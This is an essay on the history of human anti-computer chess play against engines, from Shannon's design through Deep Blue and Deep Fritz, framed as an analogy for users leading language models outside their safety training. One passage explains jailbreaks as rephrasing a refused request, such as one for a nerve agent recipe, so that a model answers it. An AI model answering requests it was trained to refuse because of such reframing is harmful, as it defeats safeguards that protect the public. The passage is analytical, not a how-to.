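# Human play against chess engines and what it predicts about users pushing language models outside their training

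## How engines and language models come to meet unfamiliar situations

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. From the late 1970s until the late 2000s, strong human players beat engines, or held them to draws, partly by steering games into positions that the engines handled badly. Then the engines became too strong. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who played two matches against engines, wrote in the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018) that by about 2010 humans no longer had a chance.

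Some users of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now similarly lead a model into conversations its developers did not prepare it for, whether on purpose or without noticing. Comparing the two cases requires knowing how each kind of system works and where its preparation stops.

### How a classical engine picks a move

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), set out the standard engine design before anyone had programmed a computer to play chess. It described a store of prepared openings, a search through possible continuations and a formula that scores positions. Engines kept all three for the next half century.

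An engine's store of openings is called its opening book. Shannon thought that a few hundred standard lines might be enough. The machine plays them from memory until the opponent makes a move outside the book or the line runs out. Shannon saw hardly any cheating in this, because masters play the opening the same way. A book helps because the point of an opening move may only become clear twenty moves later, too far ahead to calculate. When the engine leaves the book, it switches from one move to the next between repeating grandmasters' tested work and relying on its own search. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, chose odd openings against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997 to force this switch earlier.

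Once the game leaves its opening book, the engine builds a search tree. The position on the board is the root, each legal move leads along a branch to a new position, and each reply branches again. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side and two plies make a full move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so every full move multiplies the number of lines by roughly a thousand. Shannon estimated that a 40-move game has 10¹²⁰ possible lines. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The search therefore has to stop early, at positions called leaves, where the game is still undecided.

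An evaluation function gives each leaf a score without looking any further ahead. Shannon's sample version, in slightly shortened notation, is

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

where Δ stands for White's count minus Black's. The first five terms count kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights, and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are common weaknesses, and M counts legal moves, as a rough measure of how freely the pieces can move. Suppose White is a pawn up but has one more isolated pawn than Black and five fewer legal moves. The score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the engine treats the position as level. Shannon offered the smaller weights as rough estimates. He also warned that chess principles of this sort hold only statistically, and that probably every one of them has counterexamples.

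From the leaves the engine works back to the root, on the assumption that each side always picks the move that is best for it by this score. In symbols, White chooses the move i that gives

max over i of (min over j of f(Pᵢⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the position after White's move i and Black's reply j. Shannon's illustration has three moves for White and three replies to each. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. A deeper search adds further layers of max and min. The usual name for the procedure is minimax.

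An engine that cuts off every line at the same depth can stop in the middle of an exchange and misjudge the position. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, a search that stops there scores White as a queen ahead. Shannon proposed following forcing moves until the position is quiet and only then scoring it. Later engines do some version of this, called quiescence search.

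Shannon also noticed that such a machine, if it has no random element, always makes the same move in the same position, so an opponent who has won once can win again by repeating the game. He suggested choosing at random among moves of nearly equal score. This makes a loss harder to repeat but doesn't correct the bad judgement that led to it. The machine would not learn from its mistakes, which Shannon considered its chief weakness, so somebody had to improve the program.

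### The horizon effect

A quiescence search can handle exchanges, but not trouble that develops slowly. In an invented example, an engine playing Black searches 10 plies and counts only material. White has a king on g1, a knight on d2 and pawns on a2 and b2. (The letter is the square's file, a to h, and the number is its rank, 1 to 8, counted from White's side.) A black bishop can take the pawn on a2, but locked pawns keep all of Black's other pieces away from that side of the board.

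The capture is ply 1. On ply 2 White pushes the other pawn from b2 to b3, which traps the bishop, because it can reach only b1 and b3 and the white knight guards both. The white king then moves to f1, e1, d1, c1 and b2 on plies 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, and takes the bishop on ply 14.

The engine's first search ends at ply 10, with the white king on c1 and the bishop not yet under attack. Black is a pawn ahead in that position, so the engine takes the pawn. On its next turn, the search reaches ply 12 and still shows no loss. The search doesn't reach ply 14 until the turn after that, when White's pawn on b3 has already trapped the bishop. Black's best option is then to give up the bishop for that pawn too, which means losing a bishop worth three points for two pawns worth one each.

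The horizon effect is an error caused by a consequence that lies just beyond the depth an engine searches. Hans Berliner, who named the effect, traced it in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule that ends the search. In *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), he explained that whatever the evaluation function cannot detect at the end of a line of search does not exist for the program.

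Berliner's own example is worse than the one above because the engine damages its own position. White has a bishop on a4 that the black pawns are about to trap. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, which retells the case, remarks that any human player can see at once that the bishop is lost. The program searches three plies. If it retreats the bishop immediately, the search shows the trap closing. If it first pushes a pawn to attack a knight, Black has to use a move to take the pawn, the bishop retreats on the third ply, and the search stops there with the bishop apparently safe. So the program gives away the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is in the same trouble, and the program gives up something else, such as a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

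The programmer Richard Greenblatt had already partly solved this by having his program follow the most promising line for two more plies, to check that its advantage lasted. That catches a threat one move long. Berliner objected that moving the horizon could not solve the problem, because longer threats would still get past the new limit. In his experience, a master has to look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, and the best programs of the time managed about five.

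He was right about the mechanism, since any search that stops at some depth leaves later moves unexamined. But a handful of well-chosen positions cannot show how often those moves decide a game. An engine that searches deep enough may still have a horizon that hardly ever affects its results.

### Why closed positions are hard to search

In a closed position, locked pawns block the pieces. Pawns move straight ahead and capture diagonally, so when a white pawn and a black pawn stand head to head, neither can advance. Several such pairs make a wall across the board. Rooks and bishops cannot pass through it, and few exchanges are possible. Müller and Schaeffer describe the task as manoeuvring the pieces behind the wall and waiting for the right moment to break the position open, which takes a long-range understanding of where the pieces will need to be.

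Such plans are long. A player might need three moves to bring a knight to a better square, two to place the rooks behind the pawn that will advance, two to move the king to safety and one to advance the pawn. With the opponent's seven replies, those eight moves take 15 plies, and nothing has been captured yet. A 10-ply search covers only five of the eight moves, and the score at that point may show no gain. At Shannon's rate of growth, searching the remaining five plies by brute force would multiply the work about thirty million times. Engines avoid much of this by pruning, or skipping branches that cannot affect the result, but the work still grows steeply with depth.

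Searching some lines more deeply than others doesn't help much in closed positions either. Shannon proposed searching checks, captures and attacks more deeply because they leave the opponent few replies, but most of the important moves in a closed position are quiet.

Engines can also mistime a move. Berliner gave a position in which White can open a file, a column of squares, with a pawn capture whenever he likes, and Black can't prevent it. White should bring a rook to the file first and open it later. A three-ply search favours capturing immediately because it ends with White's rook in control of the open file, one ply before Black's rook challenges it and removes most of the advantage. Human players have a saying that one should not open a file before one is ready to use it. Berliner thought this extremely hard to program, since even good players sometimes misjudge when they are ready.

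Some errors in these positions have little to do with search depth. Müller and Schaeffer describe a black bishop on h8 shut in by white pawns on f6, g5 and h4. It may never get out, yet a plain material count still includes it at full value. Ten more plies of search may well end with the bishop still on h8 and the count unchanged. An old chess column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard named slow build-ups behind locked pawn chains as engines' real weakness. Its example was the King's Indian Defence, an opening in which the players often attack slowly on opposite sides of the board.

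### What "off-distribution" means

Engineers call a case off-distribution when it is unlike the cases a system was trained, tuned or tested on. The term comes from statistics, where a distribution describes which cases occur and how often. A hand-written chess engine has no training data. People wrote its rules, adjusted its weights and watched it play, so for such an engine the term can only mean positions they did not tune or test for. Engines that learn by playing themselves came later.

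Whether a position is new is a poor predictor of whether an engine will play it well. Shannon estimated the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴³, and most games soon reach one that nobody has seen before. An engine handles nearly all of these because they resemble positions for which its rules work. Problems arise when a new position lacks that resemblance, which can happen in three ways that require different fixes.

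The system may never have encountered this kind of situation. If a chess engine's programmers did not think of permanently trapped pieces, the engine has no rule for them and counts them at their usual value. Someone has to discover the case before a rule can be written for it.

An engine may also have met a situation only rarely. Suppose its developers tuned its weights on 500 games, ten of them closed. The weights will suit the other 490, and poor play in closed positions will barely affect the total score. The obvious fix is to add closed games or count them more heavily.

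In the remaining case, the system meets the situation all the time but judges it by a wrong rule. For example, the chance to win a pawn comes up in almost every game, yet Müller and Schaeffer report that most programs of the early 1990s rarely let any positional consideration outweigh a pawn, and might take one even if doing so wrecked their pawn structure or weakened their king. Such a position is not off-distribution, though people often call it that because the failure looks the same to the opponent. More examples will fix the failure only if they lead a person or a training procedure to change the rule. The horizon effect is closest to this case, because the engine scores unsettled positions as if they were settled in game after game.

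### Language models

A language model is a neural network that produces text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code in many languages. It acquires most of its knowledge and skill this way, including knowledge that its developers don't want it to share with everyone. Later, in safety training, the developers use example conversations, ratings of the model's answers and written principles to teach it how to behave and which requests to refuse. This material is far smaller than the pretraining text and covers a much narrower range of subjects, languages and styles, so a model can be fluent in some that its safety training hardly covered.

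A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, a model should refuse a direct request for a nerve agent recipe, but a working jailbreak puts the same request in a form that the model answers. Other users aren't trying to jailbreak the model but still end up far from anything in its safety training, for instance after hundreds of messages in an unusual conversation.

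The distinctions from chess also apply to language models. A request may come in a form that the safety training never included, or included only a handful of times. Or the request may be ordinary, but the model has learned a poor rule for it, such as reacting to alarming words when the harm lies in what the person means to do.

Whether the chess history predicts that such gaps will close, and how, depends on what happened to the engines' weaknesses. Engines may have lost them because they searched deeper, because programmers corrected the rules for judging positions, or because a new kind of training included positions that people had neglected. Some weaknesses may also have remained, with human players no longer able to reach them. If deeper search was the main cause, chess is encouraging about language models only to the extent that longer reasoning helps a model as deeper search helped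 engines. If wider training was the main cause, the lesson applies more directly, provided that developers can find the missing conversations.

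## 1977 to 1997: waiting, closing the position and leaving the opening book

### David Levy's waiting games

In 1968 the Scottish player David Levy bet several computer scientists that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1977 he won an exhibition game against Chess 4.5, a program from Northwestern University. The next year he won the bet by beating its successor, Chess 4.7, with three wins, one draw and one loss. He lost the game in which he chose the Latvian Gambit, a sharp opening that rewards accurate calculation.

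In 1984 Levy won all four games against Cray Blitz, then the computer world champion. Müller and Schaeffer connect this match with his motto, "do nothing but do it very well". Levy played solid moves, avoided committing himself and waited for the engine to weaken its own position.

Waiting works because chess players cannot skip a turn, so the engine must move even when it has nothing to gain. In a quiet position, no move wins anything within the engine's search, and the smaller terms in its evaluation function determine its move. Under Shannon's formula, a pawn advance that gives the pieces two more legal moves adds 0.2 to the score. The formula has no term for weak squares around the king, so it does not count any that the advance creates. Pawns cannot move backwards, so the weakness remains, and a few more moves of this kind can lose the game without any single blunder.

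In December 1989 Levy, an International Master (one title below grandmaster), lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a machine built by students at Carnegie Mellon University. Kasparov had beaten the same machine in both games of an exhibition match two months earlier. A player who waits still has to avoid mistakes, notice the engine's mistakes and then win from the better position, and doing this against the best machine now took a stronger player than Levy.

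### What grandmasters found in the engines' games

After Deep Thought and its Carnegie Mellon rival Hitech began beating grandmasters, other grandmasters studied the engines' games for weaknesses. Müller and Schaeffer sort the grandmasters' findings into six kinds: closed positions, sacrifices of material for long-term advantages, many endgames, trapped pieces and other permanent features, quiet positions, and positions outside the opening book.

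The Australian master Darryl Johansen used a closed position against Deep Thought in Sydney in 1991. He locked the centre with a pawn on move 7. After that, Black's only active plan was to advance the f-pawn, and the engine didn't find it. Between moves 15 and 22 it shuffled its pieces while Johansen prepared an attack on the other side of the board. He won in 37 moves.

In 1993 the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen played a prototype of Deep Blue and exchanged its knights, leaving it with two bishops. A pair of bishops is usually an asset, but pawns blocked the diagonals of these two. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's chief designer, thought the plan would have failed if the program had contained an explicit rule to exchange pawns and open lines for its bishops. Larsen won that game and drew the other three. The programmers had also mistakenly limited the machine's search in complex positions,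 which makes his win weaker evidence for the plan.

Sacrifices worked because engines gave pieces nearly fixed values, although a knight on a strong square can be worth more than a rook with no open file. An engine that counts winning a rook for a knight as a two-point gain will accept the trade. A human can offer the trade and play for advantages that the score leaves out.

Engines lacked endgame patterns that strong players learn. A player deciding whether to exchange into a rook-and-pawn endgame often recognises the result from similar positions, while an engine has to search far enough to find it. Deep Thought reached such an endgame against the former world champion Anatoly Karpov in 1990. With best play it was a draw. On move 59 the engine had two pawns on the same file and advanced the rear one instead of the front one, which lost a move in a race and therefore the game. Karpov, short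 of time, had missed wins of his own. Earlier in the game the engine had taken a pawn with its queen, which then could not easily return, and Karpov also missed the best way to exploit this.

Leaving the opening book adds no weakness of its own, so it helps the human only if the engine handles the resulting position badly.

Müller and Schaeffer also list the engines' strengths, which limited what the method could do. An engine that searched eight plies would not miss anything within the next four moves by each side. It did not reject moves for looking ugly, and some of those moves turned out to be good. It also never got tired, which mattered a great deal because the method relied on long, slow games.

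### Two tournament series

Single games cannot show how often the method worked. Two tournament series give larger samples, though neither recorded which players were using anti-computer play.

The Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, had equal numbers of human and computer players, and every game was between a human and a computer. In 1988 the 16 humans won 53–43. They were mostly local players, and some prided themselves on their skill at beating computers. Stronger players joined later, but the machines improved faster. The computers first won in 1993, 98½–93½. The 1994 event ended 114–114, and the computers won clearly in 1995 and 1996 and narrowly in 1997.

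Müller and Schaeffer warn that these tournaments were not a valid scientific experiment, because both line-ups changed too much from year to year. The scores probably understate the machines' progress, since the human side was also getting stronger.

The Harvard Cup in the United States is easier to interpret because all its human players were grandmasters. Each side had 25 minutes for the whole game, a fast pace that generally favours engines. The table gives the results, along with the machines' share of the points and the implied rating gap, both calculated from those results. Ratings measure playing strength. Under the standard formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%.

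| Year | Humans–machines | Machines' share | Machines' implied rating deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 13½–2½ | 16% | 290 |
| 1991 | 12–4 | 25% | 190 |
| 1992 | 18–7 | 28% | 160 |
| 1993 | 27–9 | 25% | 190 |
| 1994 | 29½–18½ | 39% | 80 |
| 1995 | 23½–12½ | 35% | 110 |

Müller and Schaeffer see an unmistakable upward trend in the machines' share. The rise was uneven, with small drops in 1993 and 1995, and the first two events had only 16 games each. But the share roughly doubled even though the strongest machines had stopped taking part. The 1989 field included Deep Thought and Hitech, while most later entrants were commercial programs on ordinary hardware.

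In 1995 the machines clearly won at Aegon but took only about a third of the points at Harvard, where all their opponents were grandmasters. The human's strength therefore mattered greatly, and players without it could not compensate by knowing the engines' weaknesses.

### Bronstein's pawn offers

David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951, was 67 when he lost to Hitech at the 1990 Aegon event. He seems to have been trying to get the engine out of its opening book. By move 16 he had moved his queen on six of his last nine turns, while Hitech brought out its other pieces and attacked. He resigned after 24 moves.

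Bronstein returned with a different approach and scored 11½ points out of 12 across the 1992 and 1993 events. He accepted the usual advice to keep positions dull and closed, but preferred complications. He would give up something small, typically a pawn, and then attack the king. He described this as psychology, a way of making the machine "feel good" so that it would play overoptimistic moves.

The evaluation function explains the effect without psychology. Suppose Black gives up a pawn for an attack worth two pawns, but the engine, playing White, values the attack at only 0.3. Black then has an advantage worth one pawn, but the engine scores the position as 0.7 in its own favour. It will take the pawn and reject any defence that returns it to reach equality, because equality scores only 0. The error affects every later choice until the attack's results fall within the engine's search depth.

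In his 1993 win over Hitech, Bronstein combined this idea with a trapped piece. On move 30 the engine's rook took a pawn and could not get out. The piece count was still level, but the trapped rook no longer played any part in the game. Bronstein won ten moves later.

Kasparov had used a similar trick in Hamburg in 1985, when he played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. Kasparov (2010) recalled getting into trouble against one of them and escaping with a sacrifice that the machine should have refused.

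### When the method failed

By the mid-1990s the standard methods for beating engines had become unreliable. At the 1995 Aegon tournament, the grandmaster Susan Polgar lost an endgame to the program MChess Pro after exchanging queens early, apparently relying on the rule that engines play endgames badly.

Her plan had a built-in conflict. Engines were programmed with less endgame knowledge than grandmasters had, but exchanging pieces also leaves fewer legal moves, so the engine can search deeper. A brute-force search that can examine six plies with 30 legal moves per position can examine between seven and eight with 15. Müller and Schaeffer describe how programmers had also been closing the knowledge gap by working through the types of endgame one by one and adding separate advice for each.

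Alexander Shabalov tried to leave the opening book at the 1994 Harvard Cup. Against the program WChess he chose the Center Game, an opening that brings White's queen out early and lets Black gain time by attacking it. On move 16 WChess gave up a pawn for better-placed pieces, the kind of decision that engines supposedly could not make. It won on move 40. In a playoff that year the grandmaster Joel Benjamin steered WChess into an endgame that he expected it to misplay, but it played the endgame correctly and the game was drawn.

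John van der Wiel had more success against the program Hiarcs at Aegon in 1995. He kept the position closed and waited, even moving a bishop and a knight back to their starting squares. Hiarcs had castled, moving its king behind the pawns on the right-hand side of the board, but then advanced those pawns, which opened lines towards its king. Van der Wiel attacked along these lines and won in 35 moves.

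Hiarcs still made the mistakes that Levy had waited for. Polgar and Shabalov relied on general beliefs about engines that did not fit the particular programs they faced.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue, 1996

IBM hired the core of the Deep Thought team in 1989 and built Deep Blue, which played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. Kasparov lost the first game but won the match 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes how he studied the machine's play after that loss, found weaknesses in it and won three of the remaining five games.

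The last game was a clear example of anti-computer play. Kasparov advanced his pawns on the left-hand side of the board until they shut in Deep Blue's rook on a8 and bishop on b8. Neither piece could leave its corner without being captured. When the IBM team resigned after 43 moves, the two sides had the same number of queens, rooks and bishops, and Deep Blue was ahead in material by one pawn.

IBM prepared for the rematch by working on this kind of weakness. In August 1996 it hired Benjamin full-time to test the machine and improve its chess knowledge. Before 1995 he had played 19 Harvard Cup games against computers without losing any. The Spanish grandmaster Miguel Illescas and several grandmasters from New York also tested the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the largest improvements were in the evaluation function, where the team had concentrated on positions that computers were known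 to play badly.

Kasparov had much less information. He had not seen any games played by the new version of Deep Blue, and Schaeffer and Plaat believe he refused to accept that it could be much better than commercial programs. He prepared to play against the usual faults of chess computers, which IBM had spent months removing from Deep Blue.

### Leaving a book that was larger than it looked

Deep Blue's handmade opening book held only a few thousand positions. The team backed it with an "extended book" built from 700,000 grandmaster games. For each position in roughly the first 30 moves of those games, the program scored every move played. A move scored higher if it was popular, recent, successful or chosen by strong players, and written comments on the games also affected the score.

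The extended book adjusted the search by giving a well-supported move a bonus of up to half a pawn, so the engine played that move unless it found a clearly better one. When the bonus was unusually large, the engine played the move without searching at all. In the second game of the 1996 match, which Kasparov won, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its ordinary book, but the extended book alone kept it in line with grandmaster practice until move 13.

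A player who wanted to leave Deep Blue's preparation therefore had to avoid several million positions. In the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov chose the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening that often leads to closed positions. In *A new era*, an account from his camp, Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recall that just before the game he settled on a variation he thought was not in the machine's database. But Deep Blue took its first nine moves from the ordinary book and the next eight automatically from the extended one. It received small bonuses for two more moves. Kasparov's 19th move finally took it beyond its stored games, but by then it had a comfortable position.

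In the third game Kasparov went much further from normal play and opened with 1.d3, the Mieses Opening. The move is playable, but grandmasters seldom choose it because it gives up most of the benefit of moving first. Kasparov expected the engine's own opening moves to be worse than the ones in its book. Within a few moves the game had turned into a form of the English Opening, a standard opening. He later gave up a pawn for active pieces, but the players traded queens and drew.

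### The other games of the 1997 match

Kasparov described his plan for the match in a *Time* article that Schaeffer and Plaat quote. He would avoid early confrontations, outmanoeuvre the machine, wait for positional mistakes and then concentrate hard when the tactics came. The Independent's *Chess* column called his opening in the first game an "anti-computer special" that kept the two armies apart. He gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and won without moving anything but pawns past the fourth row. Kasparov wrote that the strategy worked perfectly in this game but never again.

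The second game contradicted Kasparov's idea of how Deep Blue played. The machine could have won two pawns by moving its queen to b6, but it played a quiet bishop move that kept his pieces tied up. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich thought this was unusual for a computer and suspected that IBM had changed the machine's settings between games, while Kasparov hinted that a human had helped it.

Schaeffer and Plaat explain the bishop move more simply. Deep Blue first rated the queen move highest, but a deeper search lowered that move's score because Kasparov would get good play for the pawns. The machine searched for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three, and found that the bishop move kept its material gains without giving Kasparov that play.

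Kasparov resigned that game in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn by perpetual check. The drawing line was slightly too long for Deep Blue's search, but Kasparov gained nothing from this horizon error because he resigned just as it occurred.

Kasparov had the better position at some stage in each of the next three games, but all three were drawn. In the fourth game he used an opening he had never played in a tournament, accepted a cramped position and then gave up a pawn to free his pieces. Deep Blue moved its pieces without a plan, as engines often had against Levy. But Kasparov was short of time when he reached a promising endgame, and later analysis found that he had missed at least one win there and another in the fifth game. Either win would have tied the match.

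### The knight sacrifice in game 6

The match was level before the last game, in which Kasparov had Black. He chose the Caro-Kann Defence, a solid opening that he rarely played. On move 7 he pushed a pawn to h6, attacking a white knight. Players usually developed a bishop first.

Deep Blue gave up a knight for the pawn on e6, but the black king had to move to the centre and could no longer castle, and the black queen blocked one of Black's own bishops. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

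Many experts thought that Kasparov had mixed up the order of his moves. Schaeffer and Plaat favoured this explanation, citing his look of horror. In *1997 Rematch*, Seirawan, who commentated on the match, also took his expression as a sign of a slip. But Hsu suggested that the pawn move could have been deliberate anti-computer play, and Kasparov later said that he had chosen a dubious line to take the machine out of its comfort zone. The sacrifice offers no gain that a search can quickly confirm, and the programs he knew handled it badly. Some programmers had forbidden their engines to play it because they lost so often afterwards. Kasparov's expression does not settle the matter, because a failed gamble would have produced the same look of horror.

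Accounts also differ over when the IBM team prepared the move. Shapland (2022), in *Kasparov's ruin*, a player's article about the opening, puts it the day before the game but gives no source. In an interview summarised by the blog Chess Connoisseur (2009), Illescas recalled that the team had worked on this variation on the morning of the game. Illescas was part of the team, so his account deserves more weight, even though it is second-hand and he gave it twelve years later.

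The timing may matter less than the dispute suggests. Grandmasters had already played the sacrifice several times, with good results for White. If those games were in Deep Blue's database, the extended book would have favoured the move anyway. If Kasparov was gambling, he was relying on the machine having neither a prepared reply nor useful statistics from earlier games.

### The cost to the human player

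A human who avoids an engine's opening preparation usually gives up some of his own. Kasparov knew opening theory as well as anyone, but much of that knowledge was useless when he played 1.d3 or an unfamiliar defence. He admitted in writing about the second game, "While I was playing anti-computer chess I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess."

Seirawan thought Kasparov had succeeded in reaching unfamiliar openings, but that the positions did not suit him. Schaeffer and Plaat noticed that both his losses came in openings favoured by his old rival Karpov. Kasparov had studied these mostly from White's side, but in this match he had to play them as Black.

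Suppose an unusual opening makes an engine play 100 rating points below its normal strength and the human 40 points below his. The human gains 60 points relative to the engine. If the programmers then fix most of the engine's weakness, so that it loses only 30 points, the same opening leaves the human 10 points worse off than normal play would. These numbers are invented, but the engine's weakness can shrink while the human's loss stays the same, so a method that worked in 1996 could hurt the human a year later even if he played just as well.

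The match also unsettled Kasparov. After the second game, he and his team could not understand how a machine that had looked so mechanical the day before could play such subtle moves. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recall that his and the team's suspicions made it hard for him to prepare for the third game. According to Seirawan, Kasparov told his trainers after the fifth game that the match was over. A player whose plan depends on predicting the engine's mistakes can lose more than one game because of a single wrong prediction.

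After the knight sacrifice in the last game, Seirawan still thought that anti-computer play was Kasparov's best chance. On move 11 Kasparov made a pawn move that helped White open lines towards his king. Seirawan would have moved a different pawn and done as little as possible, hoping that Deep Blue would trade its attack for material, though he didn't promise that this would work. In his analysis, the engine could win Black's queen for a rook and a bishop and end up worse, because the exchanges freed Black's remaining pieces.

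Six games are too few to separate the effect of the openings from fatigue, suspicion and time trouble. There is also good evidence that Deep Blue was not yet clearly stronger than Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. Vladimir Kramnik went through the match games with Fritz on a laptop while preparing for his own match against that program, eventually played in 2002. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he reports that Fritz usually chose the same move as Deep Blue when deep calculation was needed, and often a slightly better one in positional decisions. He could not understand how Kasparov had lost.

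IBM declined a rematch, so Kasparov never got to try his normal openings against Deep Blue. In later matches against other engines, he went back to answering the king's pawn opening with the Sicilian Defence and the other replies he used against people.

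## 2002 to 2008: the last human successes against top engines

Five years after Deep Blue's win, the best engines were commercial programs that a professional could buy, study and practise against. Champions still drew matches with them, and players who knew how an engine played could lead it into positions it evaluated incorrectly.

### Kramnik and Deep Fritz, 2002

In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, played eight games in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, a multiprocessor version of the Fritz engine. His terms were much better than Kasparov's in 1997. The programmers froze the code before the match and gave him a copy to practise with for several months. If a game went past move 56, he could stop for the night and analyse the position with Fritz.

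Kramnik drew the first game and won the next two with quiet play. On move 12 of the second game, Fritz returned a bishop to its starting square. According to ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002), the engine's search predicted that Kramnik would retreat a knight, after which both sides would repeat their moves and draw. Kramnik judged the position differently and didn't retreat. Fritz later found tactics that Kramnik admitted had shocked him, but he kept the better pawn structure and reached a won endgame with only kings and pawns.

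In the third game Fritz had the better position after the opening but no plan for using it. The queens were off the board and the pawns were fairly rigid, so there was little to calculate. Kramnik said he knew he was winning when Fritz weakened its pawns on move 19, although the game lasted about 30 more moves. ChessBase's *Kramnik Fights Back to Win Game 3, Leads 2.5-0.5* (2002) attributed the loss to poor long-range planning in endgames, a weakness grandmasters had already noticed in early 1990s engines.

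Kramnik led 3–1 at the halfway point and had come close to winning the fourth game too. The Fritz team then spent the two rest days studying his wins. They could not rewrite the program, but the rules let Alexander Kure, who looked after its openings, tell it before each game which lines to play. ChessBase, the company behind Fritz, reported that the engine kept the queens on the board from then on. Fritz was still weak in simplified positions, but Kramnik could no longer reach them so easily.

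Kramnik lost the fifth game through a blunder. Fritz had put him under pressure, and he had 15 minutes left for six moves. He considered a queen move, rejected it because it lost a piece, then later played it, having forgotten why he had rejected it. According to ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002), the endgame he was trying to avoid was a draw with best play, though it would have meant hours of defence.

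In the sixth game Kramnik had a clear advantage and could have played for a small, safe gain, but he gave up a knight on move 19 to drive the black king into the open. This suited an engine that examined three million positions a second. He had planned a line that he thought won by force, but it failed to a single bishop move. He noticed this only just in time, with 15 minutes left on his clock. ChessBase's *Deep Fritz wins game six to equalise* (2002) quotes him as saying that the sacrifice might have made this the best game of his life. He resigned on move 34, and analysis the next day found that he could have held the position, as Kasparov could have in the second game of 1997. The last two games were short draws, so the match ended 4–4.

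### Which players did well

The two halves of Kramnik's match fit a pattern that the statistician Jeff Sonas found in a larger set of games. *How (not) to play chess against computers* (Sonas, 2003) compared 30 players by how often they sacrificed material and won against people of similar strength. The average grandmaster did this in 10 or 11% of games. Yasser Seirawan, Joel Benjamin and John van der Wiel did it in 7 to 9%, and all three did considerably better against engines than their ratings predicted. Kasparov, Judit Polgar and Alexander Shabalov sacrificed at least twice as often as those three, and played at least 200 rating points below expectation against engines.

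A correlation across 30 players cannot show that the sacrifices lost the points, since attacking players also differ from quiet ones in other ways. David Bronstein's pawn offers had worked at Aegon, but he faced weaker engines, and an attack that succeeds against a shallow search can fail against a deeper one.

Sonas also found that, in the previous five years of games, engines had done poorly in the Sicilian and the King's Indian, which players consider sharp, and unusually well in the French Defence and the Ruy Lopez, which players consider slow. This was the opposite of the common belief about engines, though he warned that there might be too few games to establish the true pattern. Still, players who chose an opening for its reputation had little evidence that an engine would play it badly.

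Sonas argued in a companion article, *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003), that humans were holding their ground. Top engines' performance rating against humans rose from 2444 in 1995–1997 to 2647 in 1998–2000, but gained only 62 more points by 2001–2003. That last gain came from games against weaker players. Humans rated above 2550 were scoring as well against engines as they had five years earlier, although newer engines were making large gains against older ones. Sonas thought that extra search depth mattered less against people, and that people were learning how to play machines. In his data, engines also did better as a match went on. He attributed this mainly to human fatigue, because tournaments that included both people and engines showed no such trend.

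### Kasparov's locked board, 2003

In November 2003 Kasparov played four games in New York against X3D Fritz, another version of the engine. He spoke his moves aloud and wore glasses that showed him a three-dimensional board. He drew the first game and lost the second after blundering when short of time.

In the third game he closed the position on move 6 by pushing his c-pawn past Black's d-pawn. Fritz closed the centre with its own e-pawn on move 10, which helped him. Two moves later, white and black pawns blocked each other on the b-, c-, d- and e-files, and neither side had captured anything. Sonas had suggested days earlier that programmers could make an engine avoid such positions by lowering its score for any position with all 16 pawns still on the board.

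Black's only active plan was to advance the f- and g-pawns towards White's king. Fritz never moved either pawn, much as Deep Thought had missed a similar plan against Darryl Johansen in 1991. Instead, Fritz moved its queen, bishops and knights about while Kasparov won the a-pawn, walked his king to safety behind his own pawns and prepared to break through on the left-hand side of the board.

Karsten Müller, who later wrote the history of these matches with Schaeffer, annotated the game for ChessBase and wondered in *(1) Kasparov,G (2830)* whether the programmers had forbidden the engine to weaken its king's position. His guess is plausible because Hiarcs had lost to van der Wiel in 1995 after advancing the pawns in front of its king, and a programmer might respond with a rule that deducts, say, 0.2 for each such advance. The deduction applies immediately, while the attack may gain nothing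 for ten moves. A rule that prevents a mistake in open positions would then also keep the engine from choosing the only good plan in a closed one.

Fritz lost because it couldn't find a good plan in the locked position, not because of the locked pawns alone. The game had followed one from 1948 between Samuel Reshevsky and Paul Keres for eleven moves, and Keres had won with Black, the side Fritz was playing. Fritz's score barely reflected the danger. ChessBase reported that when Fritz's team resigned on move 45, the engine still evaluated its position as only about a pawn and a half worse, although Black could no longer stop White's b-pawn from promoting or winning decisive material.

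Kasparov drew the last game, and the match ended 2–2. Grandmaster Joel Lautier, whose summary appears in Friedel (2021), *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (3)*, thought four games were too few to compare such evenly matched players. He also thought the match had taught nothing new about computer chess, because the machine had won and lost in the usual ways.

### The end of even matches, 2004 to 2006

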